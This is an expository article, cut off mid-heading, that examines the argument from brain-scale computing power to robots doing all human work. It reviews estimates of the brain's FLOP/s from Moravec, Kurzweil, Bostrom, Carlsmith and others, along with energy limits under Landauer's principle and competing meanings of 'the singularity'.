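# Brain-scale computing power and robots that could do all human work: the forecasts and the evidence

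## The argument and the units it uses

Forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence have often started from computer hardware. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and Google researcher, each estimated how much computing power would be enough to do what a human brain does. They then projected the long fall in the price of computing forward to find when a machine that powerful would become affordable, and used that date as a guide to when machines would think as well as people. Such forecasts often come with the further claim that robots could do any work people do once machines have general intelligence and factories can make robots cheaply.

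Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Some finite amount of computing power is enough to do the brain's work.
2. Computers reach that power at an affordable price.
3. Software that uses the power follows, and the result is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.
4. Such a system can control a body.
5. Manufacturers can make suitable bodies cheaply and in large numbers.
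6. Robots could therefore do all human work.

Most of these steps come from Moravec's papers. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) covered the first three in the same order: the brain's processing power, the time until hardware catches up, and the ways of creating the software.

### What each step assumes

Step 1 is modest, since any finite figure satisfies it, however large. Joseph Carlsmith assumes it without argument in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a long report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He counts any specified relation between inputs and outputs as a task. One of his examples is reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and writing, within a week, a review as good as the average referee's. His definition does not depend on whether the machine would be conscious.

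That affects which objections matter. Vernor Vinge names John Searle and Roger Penrose as the widely respected critics of thinking machines in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Searle, a philosopher, held that running a program is different from understanding anything. Someone can agree with him and still expect the program to write the review. Penrose, a physicist, argued that human mathematicians see truths that no computation can reach, and if he is right, step 1 is false.

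The trend that matters for step 2 is price-performance, the computing power that a given sum of money buys. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) thought it unlikely that anyone would use a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He expected human-like machines to make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

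The argument depends more on step 3. A fast computer without the right program can't do what a brain does, as both Moravec and Kurzweil acknowledged. Moravec (1998) answered in the book chapter *Power and Presence* that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power". His evidence was that programs had improved about as fast as researchers got better machines. Good programs for reading printed text appeared at the end of the 1980s, when widely available computers reached ten million instructions per second. These programs relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Once machines passed a hundred million instructions per second, programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples. Such cases show that faster hardware came before better software in some fields. They are weak evidence about the final progress needed for general intelligence,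 and Moravec himself notes that the data fade out well before that point.

Vinge was more cautious. He expected many false starts in developing the software, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware was much more powerful than the brain. In his view, step 2 gives the earliest plausible date, and the real date is later by an unknown amount.

The remaining steps concern bodies. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec observed that computers might soon automate most of our informational needs but still leave people with a larger number of physical tasks, such as construction, repair, cleaning and transport. He thought engineers could already build mechanical bodies adequate for manual work but lacked a mind to put in them. If so, step 4 follows closely on step 3. There was reason for doubt even then, because robotics had fallen far short of its early predictions while computers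 had exceeded theirs, as Moravec admitted in *Rise of the Robots*.

Step 5 needs separate support because minds and bodies get cheaper in different ways. Moravec pointed out that an animal has to learn for itself, but engineers can copy what one robot has learned into any number of others. Copying a trained program costs almost nothing, while each additional body needs its own metal, motors and assembly.

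Step 6 is about what robots could do. Vinge went further and expected automation to take over increasingly high-level work until technological unemployment finally happened. Moravec's earlier essay *The Universal Robot* predicted that robots would become indispensable. Full automation is the state in which machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people, but employers, customers and governments might leave much of that ability unused.

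The second half of the argument does not depend on the brain estimate. If engineers reach AGI by a route that makes the estimate irrelevant, the same questions about bodies, factories and jobs will remain. Steps 1 to 3 could also all be true while plumbing work still required humans.

### What people have meant by the singularity

Much of this discussion uses the term "the singularity", which different authors have applied to different events. The oldest idea behind it comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.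 The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

Vinge adopted the idea of an intelligence explosion and argued that people could not foresee what would follow it. He quoted an earlier use of "singularity" by the mathematician John von Neumann, who seems to have meant the ever faster pace of technology in general. For Vinge, the essence of the singularity was superhuman intelligence, and its arrival would be a point where "our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had met this problem first, since the harder they tried to extrapolate, the sooner they reached a future they could not picture. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and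 biological improvements to the human brain. Three of the four depended largely on better hardware. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a window with about four years left.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean people merging with AI. Very small machines would connect human brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, giving people millions of times the computing power they have from biology. He dates this to around 2045 by extending long-term trends. He stresses that the term is a metaphor for how hard such a change is to grasp with present intelligence, and that growth stays finite. Vinge saw no way for unaided people to keep up, but Kurzweil expects people to improve their own minds quickly enough to adapt.

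The argument about robots requires only that machines become as able as people, not that any of these events happen. Good and Vinge had more capable machines in mind, and the argument does not require people to merge with machines.

Some business leaders speak of the singularity as already here. Elon Musk posted in January 2026 that we had entered it, as Fair Observer reported, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar remark on a podcast later in the year. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that both men had said much the same a year earlier, and objected that, so far as he knew, no business leader who talked this way had defined the term. He then argued that the claim fails under each available definition: people can still switch the systems off, so technology has not escaped human control; nobody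 has merged with AI in Kurzweil's sense; and AI does not yet far surpass every human expert, as Good's definition requires. His objection about definitions holds however capable AI becomes, because nobody can check a claim whose key word has no fixed meaning. But his conclusion about Good's definition depends on his assessment of what AI systems could do when he wrote, which needs to be repeated with each new generation of models.

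### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The human brain contains around 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals, and roughly as many cells of other kinds. A typical neuron has a main body, branching dendrites that receive signals, and one long axon that carries signals away. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of charged atoms different inside and outside, which produces a voltage across the membrane. When the voltage reaches a threshold, channels open, charged atoms flow in and the voltage jumps briefly, producing a spike. The spike travels down the axon to the synapses, the junctions with other cells, where it can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters. These cross a narrow gap and open channels in the next neuron, which makes that neuron more or less likely to spike. Neuroscientists often summarise the expected size of this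 effect as one number, the synapse's weight. Weights change with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse, and this is part of how the brain learns.

This textbook account is incomplete. Carlsmith also lists chemicals that spread through the tissue and affect whole groups of cells, direct electrical connections between neurons, and glia, the non-neuronal cells, which may do more than maintenance. A brain estimate (the computing power that would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software) has to include the computation for whichever of these processes matter, and neuroscientists disagree about which do.

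Better instruments would help, but perhaps less than hoped. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor whose workings engineers understand completely. They could observe and alter every part of it. The methods revealed interesting structure in the data but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information.

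### Operations, memory and training

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these a machine does each second. Writers give the figures as powers of ten, so 10^14 is a one followed by fourteen zeros, and 10^15 is ten times as much. A V100, a processor chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, can do about 10^14 FLOP/s. Because FLOP/s measures speed, a machine with fewer FLOP/s may still be able to do the same task more slowly. Vinge mentions the possibility of running a human-level mind this way on weaker hardware, though he calls it far-fetched.

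Moravec used an older unit, MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Moravec describes an instruction as a very basic task, such as adding two ten-digit numbers or storing the result in memory. Instructions differ slightly from FLOPs, since storing a number involves no arithmetic. Estimates of the brain's computing power are too rough for the difference to matter much, and Carlsmith counts one of Moravec's calculations as one FLOP.

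A computer needs memory in proportion to its speed. Moravec's rule of thumb was one megabyte for each MIPS, which lets a computer run through its whole memory in about a second. The original Macintosh of 1984 had half a MIPS and an eighth of a megabyte, and people thought it very fast, though it could hold only small programs. The last Macintosh with the same speed had four megabytes and was intolerably slow. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data move between memory and processor, also limits performance, because arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data. Carlsmith assumes that memory and bandwidth are adequate and estimates only FLOP/s, so a computer's rated speed could reach his figure while it has too little memory or bandwidth to do the job.

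Running compute is the computing power needed to operate a finished AI system, measured in FLOP/s. Training compute is the total number of operations used to create the system, measured in FLOP. Modern systems learn from examples in a process called training, which involves running the system a great many times. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, played about five million games against itself during training.

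Carlsmith reports that ResNet-152, a program that recognises what is in a photograph, uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times more. A V100 working at full speed could classify some ten thousand images every second but would need more than a day for the training. Brain estimates cover only the compute needed to run a system, so a laboratory might own a machine that could run a brain-like system and still be nowhere near able to train one.

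Moravec saw early on that this split would be useful. He pictured big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as any that fit in a robot, doing the learning once and passing the results to every robot sold.

### "Enough" and "equivalent"

Carlsmith thinks the common question of how much computing power is equivalent to the brain has no clear meaning as it stands. He compares it to a question about bridges. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge over a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. If a brick bridge already crosses the river, you can count its bricks. If the existing bridge is steel, you can try to work out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel. If the answer is 100,000, you know that many bricks are enough, but you don't know the minimum, because a better design might use far fewer. And if somebody asks how many bricks the steel bridge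 is equivalent to, you have to ask what they want to know before you can answer.

If an estimate of the brain's computing power is sound, a computer that reaches it has enough power to do the brain's tasks, given the right software. A less powerful computer may also be enough, because the brain is only one possible design and evolution could not start again from scratch. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, expected the brain to be close to maximally efficient on at least some of the tasks that use most of its resources. If so, the brain's computing power would be close to the minimum needed for those tasks, but Carlsmith did not investigate this claim.

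Equivalence can mean several things. It can mean the minimum computing power with which any program could do the brain's tasks. It can also mean the minimum for a program that works the way the brain does, which requires specifying how similar the two must be. Carlsmith's example is the 6502 chip running the video game *Donkey Kong*. To play the game "the way the chip does it", a program might have to reproduce every transistor, only the logic gates that the transistors form, or only the overall layout. Each choice gives a different number. Simulating a V100 down to its transistors, for instance, would take far more than the 10^14 FLOP/s that the V100 itself performs. Finally, equivalence can mean the computing power that the first human-level systems will actually use. Forecasters would most like to have this figure, but studying neurons helps least in estimating it.

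The rating also depends on the direction of the comparison. Moravec rated brains by the smallest general-purpose computer that could imitate their behaviour, and reached his figure for the human brain by scaling up from the retina. He estimated that a person imitating a computer, by working through its calculations step by step, would rate less than a millionth of a MIPS.

Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by many powers of ten. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge describes, one minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. The views of another minority implied that computers fell short by a factor of as much as ten billion.

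## Estimates from counting neurons, synapses and energy

Most published estimates of the brain's computing power come from counting. The estimator multiplies the number of neurons or synapses by how often each one is active and by the amount of arithmetic needed to reproduce each event. John von Neumann did a version of this in 1958. He assumed 10^10 nerve cells with about 14 distinct impressions a second each, which comes to about 10^11 bits per second. Later simple counting estimates range from about 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second.

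Carlsmith, who reviewed these figures, warns that they aren't independent. Nearly all of them are based on the assumption that a spike arriving at a synapse is the basic unit of the brain's computation, and they differ mainly in their estimates of how many synapses and spikes there are. If that assumption is wrong, none of the figures is a good guide to the brain's computing power.

His own count is more careful than most. He is a philosopher by training, so he consulted more than 30 experts, though he doesn't think they represent the field and suspects he chose too many who favour lower figures. He counts a process inside a cell only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that sends the right signals can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry. He therefore estimates the computing power needed for ordinary signalling between neurons, for learning, and for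 any other kind of signalling.

### Spikes arriving at synapses

An average neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, which gives 10^14 to 10^15 for the whole brain. How often a spike arrives at each synapse is harder to estimate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living brains usually show rates between 0.01 and 10 times a second. Even these rates may be higher than the true average, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. One estimate is that more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent.

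Carlsmith gives most weight to the energy that spikes use. Peter Lennie, a neuroscientist, calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. When he chose every assumption to minimize the energy each spike uses, the result rose only to 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would take more than the whole body does. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1. Multiplying the low figures together and the high figures together gives between 10^13 and 10^15 synaptic events per second.

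In the simplest model, each event takes one FLOP, which adds the synapse's weight to the voltage of the receiving neuron. Most studies of how finely synapses vary in strength find only a few bits of information in each, so Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough. A standard FLOP uses 32 bits.

Real synapses are more complicated than this. Whether a spike releases any neurotransmitter depends partly on chance, with a probability below 10% at some synapses and above 90% at others. The effect on the next cell also takes time to build up and fade. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who works on brain-like circuits, allowed 40 FLOPs per event for this rise and fall alone. Carlsmith's high figure is 100 FLOPs, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves some room for anything left out. At 1 to 100 FLOPs per event, signalling at synapses needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

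This arithmetic depends heavily on whether idle synapses are counted. Carlsmith counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, while many people who plan brain simulations count it for every synapse at every time step. With a time step of one millisecond, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second. Even at one FLOP per update, the low end of this estimate is at the top of Carlsmith's range. He thinks that skipping idle synapses is a problem for chip designers and that we can learn little about the brain from it. That is reasonable if nothing relevant changes at a synapse between spikes, but learning may involve such changes.

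### Firing decisions and learning

A model also has to work out when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but this is roughly offset by how often each must be updated. A neuron's voltage changes continuously, and a model may have to update it a thousand times a second or more, while each synapse receives a spike only once a second or less.

The computing power needed depends on how much of the neuron's electrical behaviour the model includes. Artificial neural networks often use a rule called a ReLU, which passes on a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. At one FLOP per neuron every 10 milliseconds, 10^11 neurons would need 10^13 FLOP/s. The mathematician Eugene Izhikevich devised a two-equation model that reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons. It requires 13 FLOPs per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s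 for the brain. The classic Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe how the cell's ion channels open and close, require about 120 FLOPs per neuron every tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain.

Carlsmith (2020) restates this range as 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter summary of his findings. He expects many computational neuroscientists to consider the top of the range unnecessarily high.

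Part of his evidence comes from attempts to predict when real neurons will fire. In one review, simplified models captured 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, and up to 100% for some inhibitory cells. These tests overstate how well the models work, though, because the cells were in a dish and the experimenters injected current straight into the cell body, bypassing any processing by the dendrites.

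Small circuits whose function is known offer a better test. About 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives produce the rhythms that drive the stomach muscles, and Hodgkin-Huxley models that ignore the cells' shape reproduce those rhythms well. Simulations of more than 20 million versions of a simplified circuit showed that very different settings could produce much the same rhythm, so a model doesn't need to copy every detail. However, Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, told Carlsmith that most models can't reproduce the circuit's smooth changes from one rhythm to another. Those changes may depend on some of the detail that modellers leave out.

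The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns. Some physical changes in the brain are too rare to affect the estimate much. Adults grow at most hundreds of new neurons a day, and over two weeks adult mice replace only 3% to 5% of their dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit. Changes in the strength of existing synapses can be much faster. The simplest models of these changes are Hebbian rules, which adjust a synapse according to activity on both sides of it and take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the method behind most modern AI, adjusts each weight to reduce the network's error and roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. A model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi, in which each synapse holds several variables that change at different speeds, might multiply the computation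 by as much as 30.

Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per synaptic event for learning, which puts it in the same range as signalling. Lennie's energy figures give this some support, because more than half of the neocortex's energy goes on ordinary signalling, which leaves less than half for learning. But energy use is an uncertain guide to how much arithmetic a simulation would need, and some experts were open to much higher figures. Konrad Kording, for instance, suggested that as the brain learns, it may also tune its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses.

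Carlsmith estimates that signalling, firing and learning each take about 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and he gives the same range for the whole brain. He explains that he started with one FLOP per synaptic event and checked how much a hundredfold allowance would cover, so the match is weaker evidence than if he had analysed each part separately. He judges that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software.

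### How other assumptions move the figure

Kurzweil's 1999 estimate shows how much the assumed activity rate matters. He multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second each to get 2×10^16 calculations per second. His number of connections is the low end of Carlsmith's range, but at Carlsmith's firing rates the same connections would handle only 10^13 to 10^14 events per second.

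An average spike rate of 200 per second is impossible on Lennie's energy figures. The number makes more sense as a clock rate, with every connection updated once every five milliseconds. Kurzweil described a five-millisecond "reset time" when he repeated the calculation in his 2005 book. He also gave an upper figure of 10^19 there, allowing 1,000 calculations per synaptic event to account for the complicated things dendrites do.

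Bostrom's 1998 paper has a similar problem. He assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and got about 10^17 operations per second. In 1989, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle had assumed more synapses, 10^15, but only 10 impulses per second, and got about 10^16 operations per second.

In 2008 Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, estimated how much computing power it would take to copy a brain at various levels of detail. Their estimates were 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons, 10^18 for a network of individual spiking neurons, 10^25 for a model that includes the cell's metabolism, and 10^43 for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. Carlsmith notes that the figure for spiking neurons doesn't fit the method used in the rest of their table, which would give 10^19 (10^15 components,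 10 FLOPs each, a thousand times a second). At a workshop on brain emulation in 2007, an informal poll put the necessary detail between spiking neurons and metabolism. The people at the workshop were not a random sample, and they were discussing how to copy a particular brain, which may take more detail than matching what brains can do.

Two recent papers give figures within this spread or slightly above Carlsmith's part of it. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) borrows the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by energy use and asks how much machine thinking each level of energy could support. Sharma measures this thinking in units of one human brain, set at 10^16 FLOP/s with a range of 10^15 to 10^17. These figures come from earlier literature, including Sandberg and Bostrom, so they add no new evidence about the brain.

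In *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, Ma and Guo (2025) propose a new account of how the brain stores and processes information. They simulated small groups of neurons arranged in a sphere, a shape they chose because it uses little energy. They ran one five-neuron group from 221,551 starting conditions, and most of the activity settled into repeating patterns. Ma and Guo propose that the brain stores memories as such patterns and processes information in groups whose activity doesn't repeat. They then scaled the scheme up to the whole brain and converted its activity into FLOP/s in two ways. Counting each neuron's output spike as several FLOPs gives at most 1.72×10^18 FLOP/s, and working from the amount of memory the brain could operate on each second gives at most 6.24×10^18 FLOP/s.

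These are maximum figures for a hypothetical design. The simulated groups received no outside input, and nobody has shown that the cortex stores memories in this way. Ma and Guo say their architecture is poorly suited to floating-point arithmetic and that the field needs a better unit than FLOP/s.

| Source | Method | Main assumptions | Result per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | Synapses × impulses | 10^15 synapses, 10 impulses per second each | About 10^16 operations |
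| Bostrom, 1998 | Synapses × signals × bits | 5×10^14 synapses, 100 signals per second, 5 bits each | About 10^17 operations |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Connections × calculations | 10^14 connections, 200 calculations per second each | 2×10^16 calculations |
| Kurzweil, 2005 (upper figure) | The same, with an allowance for dendrites | About 10^16 synaptic events per second, 1,000 calculations each | 10^19 calculations |
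| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Copying a brain at a chosen level of detail | From populations of neurons to single molecules | 10^15 to 10^43 FLOP |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Synaptic events, firing and learning | 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 0.1 to 1 spike per second, 1 to 100 FLOPs per event | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP |
| Ma and Guo, 2025 | Hypothetical architecture of neural spheres | Converts spikes or usable memory into FLOPs | At most 1.72×10^18 or 6.24×10^18 FLOP |
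| Sharma, 2026 | Adopted from earlier literature | Rough unit for comparing energy budgets | 10^16 FLOP (range 10^15 to 10^17) |

The units in the last column differ because a "calculation", "operation" or "event" doesn't convert to a fixed number of FLOPs. The simple counts differ mostly because they assume different firing rates, and the evidence favours the low rates. Disagreement about what happens inside the neuron could affect the estimates far more.

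### The complexity of single neurons

The best evidence for very high figures comes from a 2020 study by David Beniaguev and colleagues. They used a detailed computer model of one type of pyramidal neuron from the fifth layer of the cortex. They fed it random input at its synapses, recorded its voltage and spikes, and trained artificial neural networks to predict both from the input, millisecond by millisecond. Small networks failed, but a network with seven layers of 128 channels each accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage and very accurately predicted which milliseconds contained a spike.

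The researchers also traced the difficulty to NMDA receptors, which are channels in the receiving cell whose effects last a relatively long time and depend on the cell's voltage. After the researchers removed the currents through these receptors from the detailed model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith calculated how much computation the larger network needs. Its first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps in 128 channels, which takes about 5.7 million multiplications, each followed by an addition. The other six layers need about 3.4 million more of these pairs. That makes roughly 10 million pairs for each millisecond of the neuron's activity, or 2×10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, the total is about 2×10^21 FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

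For several reasons, the brain's tasks may not need this much computation. Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of their network an upper limit and think a much smaller one might do the same job. They released their data so that others could look for one. Their network also had to predict the exact voltage and the timing of each spike, and the brain may not depend on either so precisely. Simpler models have predicted the output of detailed models of other pyramidal neurons well. In one study, a two-layer network explained 94% of the variation in a model neuron's output, compared with 82% for a single-layer network. In another, a model that added up the inputs and applied one nonlinear step predicted the voltage with over 90% accuracy.

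A more basic objection is that something can be hard to predict without being a powerful computer. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which forecasters need a supercomputer to predict but which nobody could use as a supercomputer. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested testing whether a real neuron could be taught a task that their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons do far more than they do in the simple models. Paul Christiano, the adviser to Open Philanthropy, was very sceptical that the experiment would work.

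If neurons do more computing than simple models assume, dendrites would do much of it. In one set of recordings from live animals, spikes within dendrites were five to ten times as frequent as spikes from the cell body. Spikes use a lot of energy, so the dendritic ones probably serve some purpose. Dario Amodei, then another adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of Anthropic, argued that the shape of dendrites limits how much computing they can add. A simple neuron model that adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies one nonlinear step of 10 FLOPs uses 1,010 FLOPs in total. If the inputs are instead split among ten dendritic branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own nonlinear step before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120. A branching tree can't have more junctions than inputs, so under these assumptions the increase can never exceed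 a factor of about 11.

Carlsmith points out a gap in the argument. It compares two models that both process every input at every time step, but his own estimate counts computation only when spikes arrive. If a model had to recompute 100 or 1,000 dendritic branches per neuron every millisecond, his estimate could grow by a factor of 100 or 1,000. So the shape of dendrites makes the very highest figures less likely but doesn't by itself rule out figures above the 10^13 to 10^17 range.

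Glia are a weaker reason to raise the figure. In zebrafish, glial cells called astrocytes seem to track evidence that the animal's actions aren't working and then trigger a change in behaviour, which sounds like computation. Each human astrocyte may also influence around two million synapses. But glia are only about as numerous as neurons, not ten times as numerous as textbooks used to claim, and one study estimated that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron. If each glial cell needed as much computation as a neuron, the total would roughly double, which is a small change in a range that spans a factor of 10,000.

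Carlsmith makes similar arguments about other signals. Neuropeptides are chemical messengers that spread slowly, and a neuron may fire several hundred times for each packet of them it releases. Electrical synapses are harder to dismiss because they pass current directly between cells all the time, so a model may have to update them at every step. With steps of one millisecond, these updates would take most of the computing power unless electrical synapses were about 1,000 times rarer than chemical ones. Carlsmith expects them to add little, mainly because experts treat them as minor.

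Some estimates count computation at an even smaller scale. Microtubules are protein tubes that give cells their internal structure. In 2006 Jack Tuszynski counted the states that their building blocks could take and reached about 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain. The philosopher Paul Thagard got the same total in 2002 by treating proteins as processors. Such counts show how many physical states there are, but they give no reason to think that the brain uses those states to perform tasks. The same method would also assign enormous computing power to a glass of water. Carlsmith left microtubules out of his estimate.

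### Reasons the true figure may be lower

The counting method gives far too high an answer when applied to an ordinary computer chip. A V100 has about 2×10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 clock ticks a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that it could do 2×10^19 FLOP/s. Its real capacity is about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. The example shows that counting small parts can exaggerate a machine's computing power when nobody knows how the parts work together. Because neurons and synapses aren't transistors, it doesn't show how large any error for the brain would be.

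Neurons are unreliable, and the brain seems to use large groups of them to represent a quantity that a digital computer could store once without error. In recordings from a local network of thousands of neurons, about ten variables can describe most of the activity. If the group's activity is what matters, a model could simulate those ten variables and ignore the individual cells. Carlsmith wrote that he would investigate this possibility next if he had more time.

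The brain also evolved under limits that engineers can avoid. It has to fit in a skull, run on about 20 watts, build itself from instructions in a genome of about a gigabyte or less, and use slow parts inherited from much simpler animals. Some of its machinery may exist only to get around these limits. But Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist who builds detailed models, argued that evolution works by adding complexity and that there are good reasons for the complexity it has added.

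Leaving out parts of the brain would reduce the computing estimate only modestly. The cerebellum contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, and a few people born without one reportedly have nearly normal intelligence. But others have serious difficulties, especially with movement, and a machine that has to match the brain at everything would also need to perform neurosurgery and calligraphy. Even an 80% reduction would be less than a factor of ten.

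Carlsmith finds the case for needing less than 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s stronger than the case for needing more. He adds that the comparison is uneven, because it is easier to show that a given amount of computing power is enough than to show that it is necessary.

### The energy ceiling

A different approach avoids most of these questions by asking how much computation the brain could possibly pay for. It uses a result from physics known as Landauer's principle, after Rolf Landauer, who worked at IBM. Suppose a memory cell might hold either a 0 or a 1, and a computer resets it to 0. Two possible states have become one, so the memory is more orderly than before. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total disorder to fall, so the surroundings must become more disordered, and in practice that means the computer gives off heat. The minimum amount for each erased bit is

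*k* × *T* × ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, this comes to about 3×10^-21 joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second. Dividing 20 by 3×10^-21 gives about 7×10^21 erased bits per second. The true limit should be somewhat lower, because perhaps 40% of the brain's energy goes on upkeep such as making proteins.

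This would limit FLOP/s directly if the brain did arithmetic as ordinary chips do. An 8-bit FLOP takes in two 8-bit numbers and leaves one, so it erases at least 8 bits. The brain could then perform at most 9×10^20 FLOP/s. The multiplying circuits in real chips also erase bits at intermediate steps, about 512 for an 8-bit multiplication, which would lower the limit to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

But the brain doesn't have to work like a chip, and a computation doesn't have to erase anything. A machine that adds two numbers can keep one of them next to the answer and recover the other by subtraction, so no information is lost. In principle, any computation can be run reversibly with only modestly more time and memory. Carlsmith extends his bridge comparison to cover this. If each brick needs a pound of mortar and the old bridge contains at most 100,000 pounds of mortar, then 100,000 bricks are enough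 to match it, provided the old bridge is made of brick. If it is made of steel, you can't work out from the mortar how many bricks you would need.

Converting the ceiling on erased bits into a ceiling on FLOP/s requires assuming that a useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce what such an operation achieves. The physicists Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel told Carlsmith that they expected something like this to be true. A brain takes in a lot of sensory detail and has to discard most of it to reach a simple decision, such as which way to dodge a flying rock.

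The brain's energy use provides better evidence than this general argument. A spike in the cortex dissipates at least ten billion times the Landauer minimum and sends roughly one bit along the axon. Reversible computing needs hardware that wastes almost no energy, but the brain is warm and noisy and relies on chemicals diffusing across gaps between cells. Christiano was very confident that the brain uses at least ten molecules of ATP, the cell's main fuel, to do the useful work of one FLOP. The brain can use at most about 2×10^20 of these molecules per second, which would put the limit below 2×10^19 FLOP/s. Michael Frank, a researcher in reversible computing, thought some nearly reversible process might play a part in the brain's computation, but he saw no sign that biology uses the kind of system that engineers in his field are trying to build.

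Carlsmith puts the chance that matching the brain requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s at less than 10%. He admits that this estimate relies more on the experts' confidence and the brain's evident inefficiency than on Landauer's principle. Beniaguev and colleagues modeled a single neuron with a seven-layer network. If every neuron really performed that network's arithmetic in 8-bit FLOPs, the brain would have to erase at least 1.6×10^22 bits per second, more than twice what its energy allows under Landauer's principle. So neurons can't be doing this arithmetic the way an ordinary computer would. A digital computer might still need that many FLOPs to imitate them, if neurons get the same result through a physical process that uses less energy.

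Ma and Guo use the principle in the opposite direction. They calculate that their highest figure, 6.24×10^18 FLOP/s, would need at least 2.37 watts, and they assume the brain uses 3 watts for computing and communication. The brain would then be 79% efficient, which they present as support for their estimate. The calculation shows only that the estimate is physically possible, since any lower figure would also need less than 3 watts. An efficiency of 79% is also hard to believe, given how much energy each spike wastes.

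It is also unclear how much of the brain's power goes to computation. William Levy and Victoria Calvert (2021) separated the energy neurons use for computing from the energy they use for signaling one another. Sharma, citing their work, puts the share for signaling at about 95%. If computing gets only the remaining 5% of 20 watts, or one watt, the upper limit falls from 7×10^21 to about 3×10^20 bits erased per second.

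That reduction depends on which energy use counts as moving information rather than processing it. Carlsmith cites another estimate that spikes use only 17% of the energy in grey matter, the tissue that holds most of the brain's cell bodies and synapses. A share near 95% must therefore include much more than spikes travelling down axons. Signals combine as they travel through a dendrite, so it may be impossible to separate the energy used there to move information from the energy used to process it.

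## Estimates from tasks that computers already perform

Counting estimates depend on knowing which processes inside the brain matter. A task-based estimate avoids that problem by starting from one brain function that computers already perform. The computing power they need for it is then scaled up to the whole brain. But this requires knowing whether the computer does the same job as the brain and what share of the brain does it. The rest of the brain may also be harder or easier to match than the part chosen.

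### Moravec's retina calculation

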